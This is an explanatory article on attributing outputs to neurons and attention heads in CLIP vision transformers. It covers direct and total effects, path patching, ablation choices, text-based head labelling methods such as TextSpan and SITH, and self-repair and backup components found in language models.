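# Attributing Neuron Contributions in Vision-Language Models: Attention Heads and Second-Order Effects

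## What does it mean to credit one neuron with part of CLIP's output?

Neuron attribution is the attempt to measure what a single unit inside a neural network adds to the network's output. In a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, that output is often a vector (a list of numbers) representing the image. Attribution then means finding how much of the vector comes from one unit and in which direction the unit moves it. Much of this work concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP represents images and captions as vectors in the same space, so researchers can compare a unit's contribution with the vector of a word or sentence.

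The reasons for attributing a model's output to its parts are mostly practical. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) say that knowledge of a model's insides should help people monitor it and predict how it will fail. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) note that deep networks are not guaranteed to behave well on unfamiliar inputs, and hope that even a very incomplete account of a network can help find inputs that break it. Attribution can also guide edits to a model. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) removed parts of CLIP that carried a spurious cue (a feature that moves the classifier towards a class without being part of that class), and accuracy rose on the group of images that the classifier had handled worst. As Goldowsky-Dill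 and colleagues point out, attribution only locates the parts that matter for some behaviour on some dataset and does not explain what those parts compute.

### Two encoders and one space

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs, which gives about a billion possible image-text pairings. Training raised the similarity between image and text in the 32,768 correct pairings and lowered it in the rest.

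Similarity here means cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

sim(image, text) = ⟨image vector, text vector⟩ / (‖image vector‖ · ‖text vector‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

This training allows zero-shot classification, or labelling images without any training on the task at hand. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the results with the text encoder, and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand object classes, the best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way. That matched the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images. The template alone added 1.3 points over bare class names, which can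 be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine.

In a toy example with two dimensions and two classes, the text vector for "dog" is (1, 0), the one for "cat" is (0, 1), and the image vector is (4, 3), which has length 5. The image's cosine with "dog" is 4/5 = 0.8 and with "cat" is 3/5 = 0.6, so the label is "dog". CLIP can also turn similarities into probabilities by multiplying them by a learned scale, capped at 100 during training, and applying a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. At a scale of 100, cosines of 0.27 and 0.25 become 88% and 12%, so a small shift in the image vector can reverse an answer that looks confident.

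The CLIP models in the attribution literature are old for the field. OpenAI's own date from 2021, and the open versions that Gandelsman and colleagues analyzed were trained on LAION-2B, a 2022 image-text dataset. Encoders of this type are still used, though mostly as components of larger systems. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) write in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* that the dominant way to build a language model that accepts images is still to attach a pre-trained encoder, often CLIP or its relative SigLIP. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 such systems from 70 vision encoders and three language models. They kept the encoder frozen throughout training, so the language model had to work with whatever information the encoder preserved.

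Robotics followed a similar course. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes CLIP as the preferred perceptual backbone for robot agents that take open-ended instructions. Later systems such as OpenVLA moved to SigLIP, which keeps the joint space but changes the training objective. The newest alternative, used in Google's Gemma-4 12B, drops the separate encoder and feeds pixels more or less directly to the language model. Even there, Harwath and colleagues found that the first 12 of 48 layers process an image almost independently of the accompanying text, much as an encoder would.

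### One image through the vision transformer

The most relevant image encoder here is a vision transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapted from language processing. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) use a version called ViT-B/32 as their main test model in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*.

ViT-B/32 cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A linear map turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, and the encoder adds another vector to it that marks the patch's position. The encoder then joins one extra token, the class token, to these 49 image tokens. The class token starts from the same learned values for every image, and its final value becomes the image's output vector.

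The 50 tokens then pass through 12 layers, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which is a small two-step network. Each block takes in the current token vectors after a rescaling step called layer normalization, then adds its result to the unscaled vectors. The running sum, one vector per token, is called the residual stream. No block erases the stream, but a later block can cancel what an earlier one added by adding its opposite.

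An attention block contains 12 attention heads, and these are the only parts that move information from one token to another. Each head gives every token an attention weight, and the 50 weights sum to 1. It multiplies each token's vector by a fixed value-output matrix, W, and adds up the weighted results. For the class token, the head's output is

head output = Σᵢ aᵢ W zᵢ

where zᵢ is the vector of token i and aᵢ the weight on it. The weights depend on the image. W does not.

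The MLP block treats each token separately. In this size of transformer it has 3,072 neurons per layer. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the token's 768 numbers and passes it through a non-linear function (GELU, which lets positive values through and flattens most negative ones). The result is the neuron's activation, pᵢ, on token i. The neuron then adds to that token the vector

pᵢ w

where w belongs to the neuron and never changes. So a neuron always writes along the same line in the residual stream, and the image decides only how much it writes, and with which sign. Over 12 layers there are 36,864 neurons against 144 heads, which is one reason why inspecting neurons by hand is hopeless. (OpenAI also trained CLIP models on a convolutional design, the ResNet. In those, "neuron" will mean one channel of the last convolutional block.)

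After the last layer, the encoder normalizes the class token's vector and multiplies it by a projection matrix P that maps 768 numbers to 512. The result is the image vector in the joint space. The encoder discards the final vectors of the other 49 tokens.

### The output is a sum

Because every block only adds to the stream, the final class token is its starting value plus everything that any block ever wrote to it. Projection is linear, so it applies to each piece separately. Gandelsman and colleagues write the image vector accordingly as

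image vector = P·(initial class token) + Σ P·(attention output at each layer) + Σ P·(MLP output at each layer)

For ViT-B/32, this gives 25 terms. An attention term can be divided further into its heads and the 50 tokens they draw on, and an MLP term into its neurons and a constant. Attribution is possible because every piece is itself a vector of 512 numbers in the joint space.

In the toy example, suppose one neuron contributed (1, −0.5) to the image vector (4, 3). It added 1 to the dot product with "dog" and subtracted 0.5 from the dot product with "cat", a swing of 1.5 in favour of "dog". The margin between the classes was only 1, so without this contribution the image vector is (3, 3.5) and the label becomes "cat". The cosine formula also divides by the image vector's length, but this scales every class's score equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison between classes.

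Layer normalization complicates the sum because its rescaling depends on the whole vector, so each piece's contribution depends on the others. Gandelsman and colleagues leave it out of the main derivation and treat it separately. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models, states that the sum is valid only if the scale factor stays at the value it took in the original run.

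A harder problem is that the sum includes only what each component writes directly to the class token, and a neuron writes mostly to other tokens. It acts on 50 tokens, 49 of which never reach the output by themselves. What it writes to a patch token affects the output only if a later attention head moves it to the class token, and the sum then counts it as that head's contribution. What the neuron writes to the class token may also change the input of every later block. The neuron's own term may therefore leave out much of its effect on the output.

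### Direct effect, total effect, effect along a path

A diagram with three nodes, the neuron (N), a later attention head (H) and the output (Y), helps to separate the possibilities. One arrow runs straight from N to Y and represents the residual stream. The other two run from N to H and from H to Y. Suppose N writes 2, H writes 4 plus half of what N wrote, and Y is the sum of N and H. In the normal run, H is 5 and Y is 7. We can then set N to zero in three different ways.

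The direct effect, or first-order effect, uses only the arrow from N to Y. When N is set to zero and H keeps its old value of 5, Y falls to 5, so the neuron's direct contribution was 2. For the total effect, N is set to zero and everything after it is recomputed. H falls to 4 and Y falls to 4, a loss of 3. For the effect along the path from N through H to Y, only H receives the zero, while Y still receives N's original value directly. H falls to 4 and Y falls to 6, a loss of 1.

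Here the direct effect and the path effect add up to the total, because H responds in proportion to N. Real components may not respond proportionally. Removing a neuron can change where a head attends, and a later component may increase its output to compensate, which is called self-repair. The three measurements can then disagree badly, and none of them is the "true" contribution, because each measures something different about the network.

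*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) puts the practical difference simply. Replacing a component's value usually affects all later components, whereas path patching changes what a single target receives. The technique first appeared in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the language model GPT-2 small. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later gave it a general form by writing out the network's function in full, so that the input occurs once for each path. For two residual layers f₀ and f₁ the function is

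f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

and x occurs four times. To test one path, the experimenter puts a different input into that one occurrence and leaves the other three as they were.

The number of paths doubles with every block, since a signal can either enter a block or bypass it. A neuron with three layers above it has six blocks between it and the output, which gives 64 paths, even before the blocks are divided into heads and tokens. One path bypasses every block, and three pass through a single attention block and nothing else. The "second-order" method selects those three, with the attention weights held fixed.

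Papers define these terms differently. *Interpretability in the Wild* defines a head's "direct" effect on the output as excluding routes through other heads but letting the MLP blocks recompute, so it is broader than the direct effect defined above. The most important difference is in the use of "indirect". McGrath and colleagues use it in the usual causal sense, for only the part of the effect that flows through later components. Gandelsman and colleagues, in their paper on CLIP's neurons, use "indirect effect" for the overall change when a neuron's activation is replaced and the rest of the network recomputes. That change is the total effect, the term used from here on.

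### What to put in the neuron's place

All of these measurements require ablating the neuron, which means setting it to some other value, and the choice of value affects the result. Zero ablation sets the neuron to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input, drawn at random. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the image in question, 3 on average, and 1 on another image, zero ablation removes 5 units, mean ablation removes 2, and resampling from that other image removes 4.

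Li and Janson describe two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, by giving later layers a value that belongs to a different input or a combination that never arose in training. Replacing a neuron's value with zero risks spoofing because the neuron may never be near zero in normal operation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) ran into this problem when cutting a language model down to the parts needed for one task. With zero ablation, more components had to stay in for the model to keep performing well.

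To see how much of the damage is spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the replacement constant that harms the model least and compared it with the usual choices on a name-completion task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the loss from this constant was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling, and 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation. These percentages come from one task in one small language model, and there is no reason to expect the same ones in CLIP. But the differences are large enough that the size of an ablation effect means little unless the replacement value is reported with it.

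The CLIP studies mostly use mean ablation, in two forms. For the total effect, Gandelsman and colleagues replace the neuron's activation on each token with its average for that token, then recompute the later layers. For a direct or second-order effect, the average replaces only the contribution under study in the final sum, without recomputing any layer. Both forms remove only what varies from image to image, so a neuron that added the same large vector to every image would score zero.

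## What can be read from a component's direct contribution to the output?

P projects a component's addition to the class token into the joint space. The dot product of the result with a text vector, such as the one for "snow", shows how far the component moved the image vector towards or away from that text.

The idea comes from language models, where the blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 as the logit lens. A language model such as GPT-2 multiplies its last internal vector by a fixed matrix to get one score, or logit, for each entry in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix to a vector from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers, and shows which next words already score highly there. This works only if the layers represent information in the same way. A network could rotate all its vectors after one layer and undo the rotation later without changing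 any output, but the lens would return nonsense for the layers in between. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a similar problem in practice. The lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and even where it seemed to work, drift in how layers represent features made the results hard to interpret.

In their paper on CLIP's neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues use "logit lens" as another name for the direct effect, but the two readings differ slightly. The original lens usually reads the running total at some layer, which later layers then change. The CLIP version reads what one component added, which remains a term in the final sum whatever the later layers do. It measures the direct path exactly, provided the layer-normalization scale stays fixed. Drift is still a problem for components whose output mainly serves as input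 to later layers, because that output need not be in the coding that P reads.

The experimenter also chooses which texts to compare a contribution with, because CLIP's text encoder accepts any sentence. GPT-2 can only score the tokens in its fixed vocabulary.

### Splitting the output by head and position

In their 2023 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues divide the attention terms as finely as the architecture allows. For layer l, head h and token i, the contribution to the image vector is

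c(i, l, h) = P · aᵢ W zᵢ

which is one term of the head's output, carried into the joint space by P. For ViT-B/32 this gives 12 × 12 × 50 = 7,200 vectors. Adding them up over tokens gives one vector per head. Adding them up over layers and heads gives one vector per position.

The same contributions can be summed by head or by image position, and the two sums can give quite different descriptions. In the toy space where "dog" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 1), suppose head A contributes (2, 0) from the left half of the image and (0, 1) from the right half, while head B contributes (1, 0.5) from the left and (0, 1) from the right. Head A adds (2, 1) in total, which favours "dog" by 1, and head B adds (1, 1.5), which favours "cat" by 0.5. The left half adds (3, 0.5), which favours "dog" by 2.5, and the right half adds (0, 2), which favours "cat" by 2. Both groupings add up to (3, 2.5), which favours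 "dog" by 0.5.

To handle the final layer normalization, Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation from the normal run, fold the scaling into P, and divide the leftover constant equally among all the c(i, l, h). The equal split is a convention that does not affect comparisons between heads, because it shifts every contribution to a given image by the same vector.

Grouping contributions by position produces a heatmap that scores each image patch for a given text. Applying a threshold to the heatmap separates an object from its background. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines, this segmentation method classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, against 70.3% for the best of six earlier heatmap methods. Heatmaps can also be made for single heads. In one photograph, a head that responds to places contributed towards "Photo taken in Paris, France", mostly from the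 patches showing the Eiffel Tower.

A "position" here is a token's position at the head's input. By the last layers, earlier attention has mixed information between patches, so a patch token may hold information from elsewhere in the image. The segmentation result suggests that the tokens still largely represent their own patches, at least for the main object.

### Late attention layers carry most of the variation

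To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated direct contributions in three open CLIP models and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. They ablated the contributions of all MLP layers together, then those that attention heads draw from the class token, then both.

| Model | Intact | MLP layers averaged | Class-token reads averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
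| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

Replacing the direct contribution of every MLP layer with its average across images lowers ImageNet accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points. Because mean ablation keeps the average, MLP layers may still write a great deal to the class token, as long as it is nearly the same for every image. The later paper accordingly describes their direct effects as close to constant. That goes slightly beyond the experiment, which shows only that the variation between images hardly matters for predicting ImageNet labels. Another task might depend on that variation.

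Gandelsman and colleagues then averaged the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four layers, and then it fell drastically. In the smaller ViT-B/32, attention layers 9 to 11 have the strongest direct effects. Averaging what the heads read from the class token lowered accuracy by only about one point, so most of the image-specific information in the late heads comes from the image tokens, and only a little comes from what the class token has already accumulated.

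### TextSpan, step by step

With the late heads identified, the next problem is to describe what each one contributes. A single head produces a different vector for every image, so one text will rarely do. Gandelsman and colleagues look for a set of texts T that captures as much as possible of the variation in the head's output. With c_k for the head's contribution to image k, and c_avg for its average over K images, the quantity to maximize is

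V(T) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖Proj_T(c_k − c_avg)‖²

Proj_T keeps only the part of a vector that some combination of the chosen text vectors can express. No formula gives the best set directly, so their algorithm, TextSpan, picks texts one at a time:

1. Collect the head's contributions to many images, and project the vectors of all candidate texts into the space that these contributions span.
2. For each text, compute its dot product with every contribution, and then the variance of those dot products across images.
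3. Pick the text with the highest variance.
4. Subtract from every contribution, and from every candidate text vector, the part that lies along the chosen text.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the set has the desired size.

Suppose a head's contributions to four images are (5, 1), (1, 1), (5, 3) and (1, 3), and the candidates are "red" (1, 0), "striped" (0, 1) and "pink" (0.8, 0.6). The variances are 4 for "red", 1 for "striped" and 2.92 for "pink", so the algorithm picks "red". The subtraction then leaves only the second coordinate of each contribution and shortens "pink" to (0, 0.6). In the next round, "striped" has a variance of 1 and "pink" only 0.36. "Pink" would have come second in a simple ranking, but "red" already covered most of the variance it could explain.

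Because the method uses variance, a head that added the same large "dog" vector to every image would never be labeled "dog". Each text describes a direction along which the head's output varies, so on some images the head may push the representation strongly away from that text.

ChatGPT generated the pool of 3,498 candidate sentences. After a first run, the researchers asked it for more examples of the patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. This probably made the labels more precise, but it also made those patterns easier to find than ones the researchers hadn't thought to ask about.

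They replaced the contributions of all 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 with projections onto 60 texts per head, and everything else with its average. Accuracy was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the intact model. This is weaker evidence for the texts than it seems, because each head can write in few independent directions. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) gives the rank of each head's value-output matrix in this model as 64. Apart from constant offsets, a head's output therefore has only 64 independent directions, and 60 directions chosen within that space leave little out, whatever their labels are. The comparison between pools of texts is more informative, since the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than equally large pools of common English words or random vectors at every size tested from 10 to 60 texts per head.

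### What the labelled heads look like

For some heads, the top texts clearly concern one property. These examples come from ViT-L/14, with layers numbered from 0 to 23:

| Head | Property | Some of its top five texts |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geographic location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
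| Layer 22, head 2 | Type of place | "Urban subway station", "Cozy home interior" |
| Layer 23, head 12 | Texture | "Artwork with woven basket design", "Image with houndstooth patterns" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |

The texture head's location is uncertain because the paper's full listing gives the same five texts for layer 22, head 0. The counting head seems to cover both the number of objects in a picture and pictures of numerals, which a person might well treat as separate properties.

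Other heads are much harder to interpret. The top texts for layer 21, head 4 concern dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right description, or several heads may have a clear role only in combination.

As *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out, TextSpan also doesn't provide a concept label for the list of texts it returns, and in the original work people supplied the label by reading the list. *Pruning the Paradox* proposes a Concept Consistency Score, which measures how well a head's texts agree with its assigned label.

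The labels have some support beyond the word lists. Gandelsman and colleagues searched for the images on which a head contributed most towards its top text, and these images generally matched the text, even for heads chosen at random. They also used individual heads to search for images similar to a starting picture. For the same picture, a colour head returned images of black-and-white objects, while a counting head returned images with two objects. The labels were also accurate enough to guide the removal of location heads in the spurious-cue experiment mentioned earlier. There is some replication too. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports that Basile and colleagues (2025) studied the geometry of head outputs and also found late heads that read letters.

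### Vision transformers without a text encoder

Most vision transformers have no text encoder, so their contributions lie in a space where no sentence has a vector. Many also pool or merge tokens between layers, which makes the sum harder to write down. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, address both problems. Their first procedure, RepDecompose, starts at the output and works backwards through the record of the model's computation, splitting each linear operation into a sum until it reaches a non-linear one. Their second, CompAlign, learns a linear map fᵢ for each component i that carries its contribution cᵢ into CLIP's space. Training minimizes

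average of [1 − cos(Σ fᵢ(cᵢ), CLIP's image vector)] + λ Σ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

The first part makes the mapped contributions add up to a vector pointing the same way as CLIP's vector for the same image. The second part keeps each map close to a rotation or reflection, because otherwise a map could enlarge a minor feature of a component until it looked like the component's main role.

Balasubramanian and colleagues checked the alignment to CLIP's space on DeiT, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet, whose classifier already has a vector for each of the 1,000 class names. They ran TextSpan on these vectors to get ten class names per component, then repeated the process through CLIP's space. On average, 18.5% of the names matched exactly, compared with 8% when all components shared one map and about 1% for ten names picked at random. So the alignment preserves some information, but it can also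 give a component mostly different names from those found in the model's own space, though some of the mismatches are near-synonyms.

CLIP's direct effects are concentrated in a few late layers, but this is not true of all vision models. In CLIP and in DINOv2, a model trained without labels on 142 million images, averaging the last few layers quickly reduced ImageNet accuracy to zero. In four models trained on ImageNet itself (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT), accuracy declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were averaged. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that training on ImageNet leads a model to store useful features redundantly across layers. But the six models also differ in design and amount of training data, so the cause is hard to isolate.

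Roles were also spread across components. Many encoded the same feature, and single components of Swin and MaxViT did not respond strongly to any feature, though groups of components did. The researchers therefore replaced fixed labels with a score for each component-feature pair. To score "pattern", for example, they took the space spanned by texts such as "spotted pattern" and "striped pattern", and measured how closely the component's contribution within that space correlated with the whole model's.

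Groups of components chosen this way could isolate one aspect of an image. For a leopard-print handbag, the "pattern" components retrieved images of leopards, and the "fabric" components retrieved images of bags made of similar glossy material. This search used the models' own vectors, so CLIP's space helped choose the components but did not create their specialization.

### Reading a head from its weights

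TextSpan needs a large set of images, and its results depend on which images those are. Gentile and colleagues avoid this by analysing the value-output matrix itself, which is the same for every input. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), applies singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple one-directional operations:

W = σ₁ v₁u₁ᵀ + σ₂ v₂u₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄ v₆₄u₆₄ᵀ

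Each term measures how much of the reading direction uⱼ a token contains, multiplies that amount by the strength σⱼ, and writes the result along vⱼ. The 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 therefore give 4,096 writing directions. SITH projects each one into the joint space and approximates it as a weighted sum of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday concepts. It selects the concepts one by one, using the score

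(match with the part still unexplained) + λ · (average similarity to the concepts already chosen)

The second term favours concepts that belong together. Without it, the approximations were more accurate, but a language model rated the lists as less coherent. Simply taking the most similar concepts gave coherent lists but poor approximations. Some directions were hard to describe even with 50 concepts. Still, replacing the singular vectors of the last layer with their approximations barely changed zero-shot accuracy across several datasets.

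Gentile and colleagues studied the same CLIP model as the TextSpan work, so the results can be compared head by head. For layer 22, head 7, TextSpan's texts concern winter, spring, autumn and summer, and the head's strongest singular vector corresponds to "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". For layer 20, head 4, TextSpan's texts concern pairs, trios and larger groups of people, and the strongest singular vector corresponds to "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". Although the published examples are a selection, the two methods produced compatible descriptions from different inputs and different pools of text, and the singular vectors divided a head's general theme into narrower parts.

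SITH can also show what fine-tuning changes. When Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned the model on flowers, pets and birds, the writing directions of the late heads stayed nearly the same, and the small change to the weights mostly pointed towards concepts from the new subject. Training on flowers, for instance, added directions such as "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower".

A head's weights show only what it can write. How much it writes for a given image depends on the tokens and the attention pattern, so a singular vector with a large singular value may matter little if image tokens rarely align with the direction it reads.

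### Why neurons remain unexplained

Neither line of later work reaches individual neurons. Balasubramanian and colleagues treat each MLP layer as a single component and consider only direct contributions, and Gentile and colleagues leave MLP layers to future work. The direct contribution of a neuron is easy enough to calculate:

P · p₀w

where p₀ is its activation on the class token and w is the vector it writes. If p₀ is zero, so is the direct contribution, whatever the neuron does on the other tokens. Take a neuron with an activation of 0 on the class token and 6 on each of three patches showing fur. If a later head puts an attention weight of 0.2 on each of those patches, it brings 3 × 0.2 × 6 = 3.6 units of the neuron's signal to the class token. The decomposition credits all of this to the head and none to the neuron.

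Neurons that respond on the class token are only slightly easier to study this way, because CLIP lost little accuracy when all MLP contributions were averaged. That experiment tested whole layers on one task, so a few neurons may still have a noticeable direct effect on particular images.

Comparing Pw with a list of texts, without using the activations, can miss what a neuron contributes through attention heads. A signal that travels through a head reaches the output as PWw, and W can change its direction completely. For example, a neuron whose own vector projects to "dog" could contribute "snow" through one head and "sofa" through another.

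## Why can removing a neuron hide what it does?

Unlike the direct contribution, a neuron's total effect includes whatever it sends through later attention heads. A small total effect may mean that the neuron does very little, but there are other possible explanations.

### Four ways to get a small effect

Suppose two neurons, a and b, both have the value 1, and the output is

y = min(1, a + b)

Suppose a network outputs min(1, a + b), where neurons a and b both have activation 1. The output is 1. Removing a leaves min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so the total effect of a is zero, and by symmetry so is that of b. Yet removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0, so together they account for all of it. No part of the network reacts to a single removal. The output stays the same because either neuron alone is enough to keep it at its maximum.

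The metric can also hide a neuron's effect. In the toy space where "dog" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 1), suppose a neuron contributes (0.5, 0) to the image vector (4, 3). Removing it leaves (3.5, 3), which halves the margin in favour of "dog" from 1 to 0.5. The label is still "dog", so accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy over a whole dataset can also stay the same if the removal corrects some labels and makes an equal number wrong.

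The other two explanations involve a later component whose output changes when the neuron is removed. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to a class score. In one network, a later component adds nothing while the neuron is active but adds 7 when the neuron is removed. In another, the later component always subtracts 70% of what the neuron adds.

| Network | Neuron adds | Later component adds | Class score |
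|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, intact | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Repair, neuron removed | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Erasure, intact | 10 | −7 | 3 |
| Erasure, neuron removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both networks the neuron has a direct effect of 10 and a total effect of 3, so these two measurements don't distinguish repair from erasure. The later component's contribution in the intact network does, because it is zero under repair and negative under erasure. Under repair, the neuron supplies all 10 points, and the network partly compensates when the neuron is removed. Under erasure, the class score gains only 3 points from the neuron, so the direct effect overstates its influence.

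### The Hydra effect

Most of the evidence for repair and erasure comes from language models. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model with the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that each stop just before a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For every attention and MLP layer, they measured the direct and total effects on the score of the model's top-scoring next word. They used the logit lens for the direct effect. For the total effect they used resample ablation, which replaces a layer's output with its output on another prompt from the same set.

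For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, though it should be at least as large because removal also deprives later layers of input. Outside the late layers, the two measurements were only weakly correlated. The researchers then ablated one layer at a time and measured the direct effects of all the other layers again. After they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers' contributions hardly changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. Several later MLP layers that had lowered the preferred word's score in the intact model also lowered it less after the ablation.

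A toy model captures the two extremes. Let u be the input, let x be a component that simply copies it (so x = u), and let the output be

y = x + f(x, u)

Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged if f is either of these:

- f = −x (erasure)
- f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise (self-repair)

With erasure, y is always 0, whatever x does. With self-repair, y is always u, because f supplies the value whenever x fails to.

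In practice, later layers partly compensated for an ablated layer. For each ablation, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and compared the sum with the direct effect that the ablation had removed. The relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes. In the middle layers, extra attention output and reduced erasure together restored about 70% of the lost score. Attention layers contributed more of the response after early ablations, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers erasing less.

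*Interpretability in the Wild* had already described backup heads in GPT-2 small and suggested that they might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla-style model was trained without dropout, so repair doesn't require it, though dropout may still contribute in models that use it.

The Hydra experiments ablated whole layers, so they don't show how single neurons behave. They still raise a problem for describing neurons, because an MLP layer that erases is responding to what earlier layers wrote. McGrath and colleagues warn that the neurons in such a layer may have no clear meaning in terms of the input.

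### Normalization and anti-erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They tested several families of language models, in most cases on a million tokens, and defined repair as

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect

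If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many late heads showed repair on average, at least on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. But the amount varied enormously from token to token, and the score sometimes rose after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda therefore reject simple rules such as "late heads are 70% repaired". The 70% found in Chinchilla is best read as an average for whole layers on one type of prompt.

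Some of this repair happens without any component taking over. In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer seemed to be repaired, although that model runs attention and MLP in parallel and so has no further block after them. What remains is the final normalization. It divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head with a large direct effect tends to agree with the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The scale falls from S to S′, and everything that is left gets larger:

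change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If the score is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% difference in scale makes the head's contribution look almost 40% smaller than it is.

Zero ablation is the method most prone to this problem. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalization scale fell on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Across many layers, normalization offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda had to cap each token's value between 0 and 100% to get this figure, and they treat it as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate. In a CLIP classifier, this kind of compensation would affect confidence more than accuracy because it rescales every class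 score equally.

Erasure depended on a small number of neurons in each case. In the final MLP layer, the neurons that compensated most for an ablation usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model, which weakened after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. For one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of 11,008 neurons made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Many other neurons changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out.

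These problems make ablation less reliable, but it is still useful. Rushing and Nanda think that some apparent repair may be a side effect of the unnatural states that ablation creates. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, freezing the normalization scale, or replacing full ablation with path patching. They also note that a search for important components can still work despite partial repair, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Components near the cutoff are the most likely to be wrongly included or left out.

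### Searching for hidden backups

A backup that does nothing in the intact model will escape any method that tests components one at a time. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that such a backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that is irrelevant. The two differ only after the component they might replace has gone. The method they propose therefore ablates each candidate u twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set S:

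score(u) = E(effect of removing u without S) − E(effect of removing u with S present)

Here E measures the size of an effect as the variance of the changes in the word scores, weighted by the probabilities the intact model gave those words and averaged over inputs. A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. In the saturation example, b would score highly because removing it does nothing while a is present but changes the output by 1 once a is gone.

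The test case was the GPT-2 small circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Three heads are mainly responsible for writing "Mary". Removing all three lowers the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads roughly triple their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

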